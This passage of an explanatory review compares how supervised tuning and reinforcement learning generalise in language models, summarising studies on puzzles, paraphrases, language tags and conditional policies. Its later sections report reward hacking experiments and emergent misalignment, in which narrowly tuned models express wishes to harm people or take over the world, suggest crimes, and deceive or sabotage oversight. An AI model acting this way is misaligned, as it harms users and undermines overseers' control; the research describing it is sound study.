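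Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead. As in the earlier study, success with the new instructions usually rose briefly during training, then fell to nearly zero. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the card game.

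They then built a deliberately inconsistent test, in which the prompt told the model to answer with numbers but the program gave credit only for the old words. Success on this test closely tracked success on ordinary puzzles. The model had worked out the right move but answered in the words it was trained on, so the low scores came more from failing to follow the new instruction than from failing to solve the puzzle.

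Varying the instructions largely solved the problem. For each Sokoban example, the researchers chose four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. In the card game, they trained on several sets of card values. The models then did much better on instructions absent from training and kept most of their performance on familiar ones. Success on the inconsistent test collapsed, as expected if the models had started to follow the prompt.

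Models trained only on final answers did much worse on harder puzzles, when the Sokoban grid grew from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10, when there were two boxes instead of one, or when the card game used five cards. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples helped considerably. With both varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on these tasks. According to a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, other studies also found that worked reasoning matters, though one found that it can be too long as well as too short.

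The experiment refutes the idea that supervised tuning can only memorise, but reinforcement learning keeps two advantages. The worked reasoning came from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the supervised models were learning from the results of reinforcement learning. Varying the instructions in training also makes the test less unfamiliar, because a model trained on many card values has already had examples of the kind of change it is tested on. Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning held up even though the rule never varied in training.

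### Matching the amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave supervised tuning too little data. In their experiments, the model generates eight responses to each problem during reinforcement learning, while the usual supervised dataset contains one correct response per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions about other subjects, including science, planning, medicine and everyday physical knowledge. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these 12 sets from 33.8 to 43.8.

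The supervised tuning runs differed in the number and source of responses. Some responses came from the model that had just been trained with reinforcement learning, and others from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model.

| Source of the responses | One per problem | About 138,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained with reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
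| 50% from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% from that model, 90% from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With one response per problem, the best mixture, 70% to 30%, scored 40.1, well below reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning matched reinforcement learning when it used the same number of responses, about 138,000, and the 90% to 10% mixture scored slightly higher.

About 98,600 of the 138,000 responses ended in a wrong answer, but training on them did no apparent harm. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones did not raise the score, and two other language models rated the steps as mostly right in 82% and 91% of a sample of the wrong responses. Repeating a smaller set of responses for a similar amount of computation gave worse results, so longer training alone does not explain the benefit.

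The lead of 44.4 over 43.8 is too small to show that either method is better. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the uncertainty in the difference is roughly as large as the difference. These errors cover only the choice of test questions, since Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure variation between runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5.

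In the best data mixture, nine-tenths of the responses came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. With data from Qwen3-14B alone, even at full size, supervised tuning was about seven points behind. The results therefore show that supervised tuning can pass on the broader improvement once reinforcement learning has produced suitable responses, but not that developers could skip reinforcement learning and get the same effect from a stronger model's answers.

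One reason may be that a model learns more easily from text resembling its own. Yu and colleagues' survey describes several methods that exploit this, such as choosing the teacher's responses to which the student already gives a high probability. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that accept images, instead filters the supervised examples to narrow the gap. According to Hou and colleagues, the study's explanation is that reinforcement learning implicitly favours problems of medium difficulty. GRPO's relative scoring produces such a preference, since the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong.

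### Scores below chance

Some of the scores behind these averages are suspiciously low. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so random guessing should get about 10%. The model scored 1.1% after supervised tuning on one Qwen3-14B response per problem, and 0.7% or 1.2% with some mixtures. Lack of knowledge alone would not put a model that far below chance. More likely, the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the expected form, or the response ended before giving one.

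Hou and colleagues do not report how often either happened, so the role of format remains unconfirmed. One can still see how much the comparison depends on this test and its close relative, MMLU-Pro+, by recalculating the averages without them:

| Model, with one response per problem for supervised tuning | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
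| Supervised, Qwen3-14B's responses | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| Supervised, responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Supervised, 70% to 30% mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |

Without those two tests, supervised tuning on the mixture scores only 0.2 points below reinforcement learning, before any increase in the number of responses. Even tuning on the data from Qwen3-14B scores three points below instead of nine. Much of the apparent failure of supervised tuning to generalise therefore comes from two tests on which the tuned models may have answered in the wrong format.

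Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning could come from learning to state an answer clearly, as with Kung and Peng's instruction-tuned models. Four of the 12 tests account for nearly nine-tenths of the ten-point average improvement, and the base model scored only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro and 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, two of those four. The average gain on the other eight tests was 1.7 points.

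Scores on individual tests also varied erratically. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, the model scored 28.2% after training on equal parts from the two sources and 52.9% after training on a 30/70 mixture. Such large swings make small differences in the overall average even harder to interpret.

### Rare ways of solving a problem

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the variety of solution methods it contains. They had another language model label the methods in each response and identified 138, such as factoring, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. A dataset with eight responses per problem includes more examples of the rare methods than a dataset with one. Models trained on the larger datasets also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, and reached more correct answers with them.

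To test whether the training data caused this, they trained a model on responses that used only the common methods. Its uses of rare methods on MMLU-Pro fell from 550 to 455, and the number that led to a correct answer fell from 108 to 40. This is reasonable evidence that examples of rare methods encourage a model to use them. It is weaker evidence that such examples explain the overall scores, because the experiment counted uses of methods on tests where format may have affected the marking.

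Their theorem describes how such an effect could arise in a very simple network. Each question has many correct solutions, and each solution has its own clue in the prompt. The network already maps each clue to its solution, and training only changes how much weight it gives each clue. In the supervised data, one solution to each question is common and the others are rare. At test time, the prompt contains only one kind of clue, so only the matching solution is correct.

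Supervised tuning strengthens attention to a clue more when its solution appears more often in the data. The network can therefore get almost every training question right and still fail when a prompt contains only a rare clue. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct solution equally, so the network learns to use all the clues. In the theorem, reinforcement learning succeeds on every such test prompt, while supervised tuning succeeds if the solution was common enough in the data. If the solution was too rare, the supervised network answers correctly with probability at most one half.

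These assumptions favour reinforcement learning. The network starts with equal attention on all the clues, and training uses the exact average reward over all possible solutions. A real model learns only from the solutions it generates, so it may never find a rare one. The theorem also assumes that pretraining has already supplied the link between clues and solutions, so it describes eliciting existing knowledge rather than learning something new.

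### What changes inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined how the two methods change a model internally. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised tuning on a stronger model's reasoning.

To compare the copies, they trained a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the internal activations of several models with one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of activation, and only a few are active at a time. Each feature has a separate set of weights for reconstructing each model's activations, and the sizes of these weights indicate where the feature matters:

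$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

A score of 0.5 means the base and tuned models share the feature equally. A score near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the tuned model, and a score near 0 means tuning has largely removed it.

Most features had scores near 0.5 under both methods. Supervised tuning produced many more features with extreme scores, so it added and removed more features than reinforcement learning did. Its new features appeared early and stayed, while the features most specific to reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training.

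This fits the finding that supervised tuning damages existing abilities, but the training method was not the only difference. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 50 times higher for supervised tuning. The supervised examples also came from a single teacher, whose style the model had to adopt. Either difference could have caused larger internal changes.

The researchers looked for features that might explain improvements outside mathematics. From five sets of questions about science, medicine and common sense, they picked those that the model answered correctly after reinforcement learning but not before. They then selected the features that had become more active on those questions in all five sets. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

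Disabling these features caused the models trained with reinforcement learning to get 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong. Amplifying the features in the base models caused them to get 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions right. The effects also appeared on a test of logic and a test of everyday physics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it, which would support the elicitation claim.

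The choice of questions makes these effects look more impressive than they are. The base model had answered every selected question wrong and the trained model had answered every one right, so an intervention could only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. If amplifying the features just made the base model abandon its answer to a four-option question and pick another at random, it would be right a third of the time. Most of the reported gains on such questions are near or below that level, though the 55.6% on one science test is clearly above it. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the ones they selected.

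### New combinations of familiar parts

A model that has learned the meanings of "jump twice" and "turn left" should be able to carry out "jump twice and turn left" even if it has never trained on that combination. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. Testing for it is useful because the tuning data contain all the parts and rules but not the combination.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested it on four sets of tasks. In SCAN, the model translates commands into sequences of actions, so the example above becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ, it translates sentences or questions into logical formulas or database queries. Fu and Liu gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned, further supervised tuning and then compared results with and without reinforcement learning.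 The reward was 1 for an exact match with the correct output and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Llama: supervised | Llama: reinforcement learning | Qwen: supervised | Qwen: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
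| CFQ, average of three tests | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but usually by only a few points. The largest gain was on longer SCAN sequences, where the models still failed about four times in five. Accuracy fell further as the sequences grew longer. If the models had fully learned the rule for joining commands, adding a few more commands should not have lowered accuracy so much.

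Supervised models and models trained with reinforcement learning also made different mistakes. On CFQ and GeoQuery, Fu and Liu counted how often each run of three output tokens in a wrong answer had appeared in the training data, leaving out runs that belonged to the correct answer. The supervised models used more of the runs that were common in training. They were more likely to fall back on familiar fragments of output when they met a new combination. This is a limited form of the behaviour we would expect if the overlap claim were true, since it concerns only the wording of wrong outputs.

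SCAN has been public since 2018, so its commands may have been in the pretraining data even though the test combinations were missing from the tuning data.

### New solutions or likelier ones

Reinforcement learning could raise scores by enabling a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or by making it more likely to write solutions it could already find. To separate these effects, researchers let a model attempt each problem several times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the probability of success on each attempt is $p$, then for a single problem

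$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve pass@1 without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

With several problems, the ranking of two models can even reverse as $k$ grows. Suppose there are only three problems, and training changes the probability of solving them as follows (the numbers are invented):

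| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, each attempt | 10% | 60% |
| Problem B, each attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Problem C, each attempt | 0% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 4% | 20% |
| Average pass@10 | 28% | 33% |
| Average pass@100 | 62% | 33% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is much better than the base model if the user wants one answer. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems, because training has made the model concentrate on solutions to some problems and lose the solutions it occasionally found to others.

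Fu and Liu measured Llama's pass@k on the longer SCAN sequences. They tried a second reward that gave partial credit for the right actions and the right structure.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match only | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

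Reinforcement learning with partial credit more than doubled the supervised model's score on the first attempt, but its advantage after ten attempts was less than one point. The supervised model could already write nearly as many of the correct sequences but gave them too little probability. On this test, reinforcement learning mostly made those sequences more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether that is true in general. According to Hou and colleagues' summary of the literature, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made correct reasoning in mathematics and coding more likely without expanding the range of problems the model could solve. Shao and colleagues found that reasoning can improve even with random rewards under some conditions. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so in those cases the model must already have had the ability.

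Other studies found that reinforcement learning did produce new abilities. Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts a correct answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Many mathematics problems have short numerical answers, and with enough attempts a model may reach some of them by luck. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, reinforcement learning did extend what the base model could do. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that much longer training produced strategies that they could not get from the base model. Sun and colleagues found more limited gains. Their trained models could recombine skills they had learned, but remained weak on problems that required a fundamentally different approach.

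Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. Language models give almost every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write nearly any proof. If training raises the chance of a correct solution from one in a trillion to one in two, it has only made a possible output more likely, but in practice nobody could have found that solution by sampling from the base model. The elicitation claim is therefore informative only if it sets a limit on the number of attempts.

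## Tests that set wording against meaning

A test score rarely shows whether a model used the meaning of a question or some feature of its wording, because on most inputs both lead to the same answer. The most direct test of the overlap claim uses inputs on which they lead to different answers. Researchers can reword a question without changing its meaning, or change its meaning while keeping nearly all the wording. If the overlap claim is right, the model should fail on the reworded questions and give the original answer when only the meaning has changed substantially.

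### Letter puzzles in a reordered alphabet

If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. A model could reach the same answer from habit, since m follows l in countless training texts. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave such puzzles to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but printed the alphabet in a new order. Suppose that e and m change places:

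a b c d **m** f g h i j k l **e** n o p …

Lewis and Mitchell tested people and models on letter-string analogies in altered alphabets. If e and m swap places, for example, abcd changes to abcm and ijkl should change to ijke, but a model that relies on the usual alphabet will still answer ijkm. People coped well with the new alphabets, while the models' scores fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

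Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at then. GPT-4 solved such puzzles when it could write and run code to do the counting. A wrong answer could therefore come from poor counting or from reliance on familiar text. The models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models would do.

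### Grammatical patterns tied to subjects

Surface cues can be grammatical patterns as well as particular words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. If questions about geography usually have one template and questions about food another, a model could use the template to guess what kind of answer to give. In the paper's main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has similar grammar but makes no sense.

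A template $\tau$ can serve as a cue to a subject $d$ when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

$$p(\tau \mid d) \gg p(\tau)$$

To test whether models use such cues, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had a template of its own. The facts came from Wikipedia and linked pairs such as Paris and France. The sentences were deliberately vague, so that their words would not reveal the subject. For facts about countries, the test versions looked like this:

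| Version | Text for the model to complete |
|---|---|
| Training wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
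| Paraphrase with new grammar | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

The researchers also borrowed templates from other subjects. For example, they asked about a country with the template that the training data had used for genres of creative works. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 in three sizes. The largest, with 13 billion weights, had these accuracies:

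| Version | Instruction-tuned: usual template | Borrowed template | Base: usual template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 94% | 40% | 94% | 37% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% | 92% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% | 92% | 43% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% | 7% | 9% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% | 81% | 55% |

With the training wording, a borrowed template lowered the six models' scores by 41 to 57 points. Neither size nor earlier instruction tuning removed the effect. But a paraphrase with new grammar for the same subject lowered the largest models' scores much less, by 10 points for the tuned version and 13 for the base model, which is evidence against the overlap claim. The smallest models did much worse on paraphrases, scoring 53% for the tuned version and 47% for the base model.

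The nonsense question about Paris is atypical of these results. With random words, no model scored above 28%, so grammar alone was seldom enough. The high scores with antonyms may be less damaging than they look, because the sentence in the table reverses two words at once. To "lack" a "detachment" is roughly to have a connection, so "France" is still a sensible completion.

The vague sentences also gave the models little besides the template to indicate which fact the researchers wanted. Given Catalonia and the template for "what kind of thing is this?", one model answered "province". Shaib and colleagues counted this as wrong because the expected answer was Spain, but the model had used the template exactly as the training data did. The experiment shows that a model can learn to infer the topic from grammar, but not that it relies on grammar over words when the words also make the topic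 clear.

For a more realistic test, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a public collection of tuning examples written from fixed templates. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. They classed the templates that a model handled correctly as familiar and the rest as borrowed, then replaced words with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% on familiar templates and 48% on borrowed ones. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick's was 33% on both.

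Sorting the templates this way would produce a drop in almost any model sensitive to phrasing. A confusing template goes into the "borrowed" group because the model failed on it, and it will probably still be confusing after synonyms replace a few words. OLMo was also the only model known to have trained on this data, and the tests did not include reasoning models. Shaib and colleagues also found that a model's refusals can depend on the grammatical pattern of a request as well as on what it asks for.

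### Training that fits two rules

The OLMo models learned a code that their training data made useful. Another group of researchers studied training data that neither reward nor penalise a surface rule. They asked whether developers could repair a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, using only situations where it already behaves well.

Suppose a prompt tells the model to follow the metadata, includes a tag that gives the language as English, and asks how to make a cake. An answer in English fits two rules, "follow the language tag" and "always answer in English". If the tag says Spanish, the first rule requires an answer in Spanish and the second still requires English. The model, usually a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, initially followed the tag in both languages. After training on English tags alone, it answered in English even when the tag said Spanish.

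Nothing in the training examples told the model to ignore a Spanish tag. It was also not learning to answer in English when asked, because in this setting and several others it already did what the training prompts required over 95% of the time. The researchers tried many such pairs of prompts, and the results varied:

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Behaviour in the test after training |
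|---|---|---|
| Follow the tag: English | Follow the tag: Spanish | Answers in English |
| Follow the tag: Spanish | Follow the tag: English | Still answers in English, as told |
| Solve the problem correctly | Make at least one arithmetic mistake | Solves it correctly |
| Write like a child if the year is 2025; it is 2025 | The same, but it is 2026 | Writes like a child |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |
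| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Still mentions cats, as told |

They called it transfer when the model switched to the other rule on the test prompts. To count, a model also had to keep more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They compared four kinds of training:

- supervised tuning on another model's answers, often those of GPT-4o mini
- supervised tuning on the model's own answers, known as self-distillation
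- reinforcement learning with two different reward functions

All four could cause transfer, but training on another model's answers did so most often. The trained model ended up with a habit that neither model had at the start. Simple copying does not explain this, because the other model also followed a Spanish tag when it saw one. The choice of other model also affected how quickly transfer occurred, and sometimes whether it occurred.

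Transfer still occurred when the researchers replaced 90% of the training examples with unrelated instructions and responses from two public collections, Alpaca and OpenOrca. If the added examples had only diluted the others, transfer should have taken ten times as many steps, but most runs needed fewer than that. General practice at following instructions evidently did little to preserve the model's habit of reading the tag.

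### Variety and small differences in wording

Varying the tag itself during training did keep the model from ignoring it. When the training tags switched at random between English, French and German, the model later followed a Spanish tag. Always answering in English does not fit such data, so the model has to keep using the tag. Lin, Sang and colleagues found a similar result in card-game experiments, where varied instructions made supervised tuning carry over to new instructions.

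The kind of variety matters, though. When the examples had tags for English, British English and Scottish English, the model still learned to ignore Spanish, because it could satisfy all three tags by always writing some form of English.

Transfer was also more common when the training and test prompts were nearly identical. Some prompts described two behaviours and used a number to choose between them, such as "refuse to write the haiku" below 0.9 and "write the haiku" above it. Training on one side of the threshold usually made the model ignore the number. Transfer was much less common when the prompt only asked for the haiku or told the model to refuse. The researchers suggest that similar wording makes transfer unusually easy, so behaviour may be easier to remove in studies that mark the difference between training and deployment with a few tokens.

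Wording had a large effect in experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on 1,073 examples of reward hacking, with prompts that openly asked for the hacks. When told not to hack, the model then did so much less than a model trained without such prompts. The benefit disappeared when the instruction was given as a flag set to 0 or 1. Changing the order of the two options in the test prompt partly restored the benefit, and rewording the test prompt restored it more fully, although the meaning was the same in every version.

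These patterns still predict individual cases poorly. Plants and animals gave a different result from elephants and cats, for no clear reason. The reversed language case is also puzzling. The model may keep answering in English because it saw more English than Spanish in pretraining, but the researchers found this explanation unsatisfying. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* describes earlier experiments of the same kind, including one in which training in Spanish did spread. In that experiment, the instructions were in Spanish and a flag selected the language.

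Within the Qwen family, transfer was less likely in smaller models. The researchers were not fully confident of this trend, because the effect of the learning rate may also depend on model size, but it does not support the idea that larger models will follow the instruction more reliably.

### General damage or a new rule

A critic of the experiments suggested a simpler explanation, that supervised tuning on text a model would not write itself may weaken instruction following in general, and ignoring the Spanish tag could be one symptom. Even tuning on a model's own answers causes some of this damage, because the model changes during training while the stored answers do not. The company Thinking Machines had found that tuning Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

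The explanation fits the finding that other models' answers had the strongest effect. The experiment with 90% instruction data doesn't rule it out, because those responses also came from elsewhere and could have done their own damage. But the explanation can't account for transfer under reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh responses, though transfer was less common there.

According to *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, high learning rates sometimes caused transfer much more efficiently than low ones. In some settings, if 100 steps at a high rate removed a behaviour, even 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate would not have been enough, though one would expect 1,000 to suffice. Many models trained at high rates also did worse on tests of reasoning or instruction following. Training on a few dozen further examples often restored most of the lost performance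 without undoing much of the transfer, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed these abilities rather than erased them.

The researchers replied to the critic that transfer was also common at a lower learning rate, where they saw no sign of damage large enough to explain it. They then tightened their criterion by also requiring a model to keep more than 90% of its original score on a set of olympiad problems and on FollowBench, another test of instruction following. Their broad conclusions held, and self-distillation looked more effective than before because it did less damage to the models.

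General damage is therefore unlikely to explain all the results. A model can still pass after losing almost a tenth of its FollowBench score, so some individual cases may result from wider damage. The new criterion also changed some of the findings on mixed data. Mixing in the original model's responses to unrelated prompts preserved abilities better but reduced transfer more than the Alpaca data had.

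### Why a model might stop reading a tag

A very simple model shows how an unused instruction could lose its effect. Suppose a prediction depends on an ordinary input $x$ and a flag $f$:

$$\hat{y} = a x + b f$$

If the flag is always 0 in training, the term $bf$ is always 0, and the value of $b$ has no effect on the errors. Many training methods also include a small penalty on large weights. With a penalty of $\lambda b^2$ and a learning rate $\eta$, each training step changes $b$ to

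$$b \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\, b$$

If each step shrinks $b$ by 1%, about 37% of it remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The prediction is then almost the same whether the flag is 0 or 1. If some training examples have the flag set to 1, a shrinking $b$ causes errors, and training pushes it back up. This would explain both why transfer is easy with flags and why varied tags give protection.

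It does not explain why the model forgets the tag before it forgets everything else. Questions about cakes don't use most of what the model knows about science either, yet its scores on general tests hardly fell. Another possibility is that ignoring the tag helps slightly in training, because an instruction about format might occasionally cause the original model to make a mistake that a model ignoring the instruction would avoid. But a model trained on its own answers already predicts them as well as it can, and transfer happened there too. The researchers doubt that any short theory will cover all the cases.

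### Reinforcement learning that selects among policies

In a different construction, the cue decides from the start whether the model will help. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, used school science questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the top. They tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters:

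| | Questions marked A | Questions marked B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

Each response began with the character's name. The 1,500 training examples used the same 375 questions for both characters and both labels. After this tuning, the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on questions marked A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model chose.

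They describe the model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a way of responding to prompts:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of choosing policy $i$. If training changes only these weights, the push on each one is proportional to $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice correctly answers 60% of the questions marked A and Bob always refuses them. With equal weights, the average reward is 0.3, so the push is $+0.15$ for Alice and $-0.15$ for Bob. Alice's weight grows until Bob's reaches zero. Accuracy on A rises from 30% to 60%, and accuracy on B falls from 30% to zero.

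The real model behaved much like this, coming to choose Alice almost every time. When the researchers always took its most probable next token, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. In a preliminary run with sampled answers, accuracy on A rose from 30% to 60%, as the calculation predicts. Training on B instead made the model choose Bob and destroyed its performance on A. Since both sets contained the same questions, the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

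Barzdukas and colleagues extended the design to six labels and 20 policies, each answering questions with three of the labels and refusing the rest. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E, so the training did not make the model helpful on the other labels.

Another version used years as labels. Each of three policies was to answer questions marked up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. The model mostly used the 2024 policy at first. Reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy in 81% of cases, and further training on questions marked 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy in 96%. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Developers could therefore keep updating a model on recent tasks and still find that it fails on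 the next year's.

The effect also appeared without the artificial labels. When one policy answered reading comprehension questions and refused science questions, and the other did the reverse, training on either kind again reduced the other to zero. The effect also appeared with the original labels in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model. The separation was slightly less complete when the policies reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving names.

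### From built cases to ordinary training

Barzdukas and colleagues put the conditional policies into the model before reinforcement learning began, so their experiment cannot show how often ordinary pretraining or tuning creates such policies. They acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different, and they found it hard to make several parts of the design more realistic at once. They do show that a model's scores can rise in training while it fails completely on the same questions under another label.

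The experiments with language tags are closer to practice, because most of them started from a released model with no special preparation and the training examples were ordinary good answers. But the researchers did not choose their settings at random, so the share that transferred does not estimate how often this happens in chat models. Their training prompts were also far narrower than a normal tuning collection, which contains many kinds of instruction and should exclude many simple rules.

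Even large tuning datasets have features that hardly vary. A developer may use the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) in every example. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that fixed prompts, formatting tokens and repeated phrases can teach a model to show a behaviour only when those cues are present. InstructGPT's tuning data was nearly all in English, which may be why the model often answered prompts in other languages in English, although no one has tested this.

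The rule a model learns can also depend on its earlier training. Between pretraining and tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour. Two models trained on different documents could adopt different values after identical tuning, because the tuning examples fitted both sets of values, just as English answers fit both language rules. Developers can therefore influence how a model generalises without changing the tuning examples.

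Surface cues can clearly control a tuned model's answers, and in the Qwen experiments they did so in a model far larger than most in this field. But the overlap claim also requires models to fail when the wording is new, and the largest OLMo models mostly coped with paraphrases. The Qwen model failed on familiar wording, often with only one word changed, because it gave the familiar response when the changed word called for a different one.

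## How training on narrow examples changes conduct elsewhere

In the experiments with language tags, the test prompts often differed from the training prompts by a single word. Researchers can also test a model on prompts very different from its training examples. They tune it on one narrow kind of example, such as Python code or advice about cars, and then question it on subjects that don't appear in the examples. If the overlap claim were true of the tuning data, the tuning should not change the model's answers to those questions.

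### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that models tuned this way express desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means conduct that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

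Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 prompts, most about other subjects. When one prompt asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

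| Training | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers in any of the eight subjects | Broad misalignment |
| Correct answers in the same subjects | None |
| Wrong answers, given to a GPT-4o without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning with exploitable coding tasks | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
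| Text written by people | Broad misalignment only if the tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned |

The copies tuned on correct answers show that neither the subject matter nor tuning itself was the cause. The version without safety training shows that tuning did not merely weaken the model's refusals. The result for text written by people is a reason for caution, because a language model wrote most of the data that produced strong effects, and ordinary tuning data may be less uniform.

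The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned through reinforcement learning, in which it received only a score for each of its own answers and no written examples of bad conduct. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

*Weird Generalization* (2025) reports a related experiment that involved no harmful content. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues describe how it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The bird names and this answer have almost nothing in common except the period they come from.

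### Characters learned in pretraining

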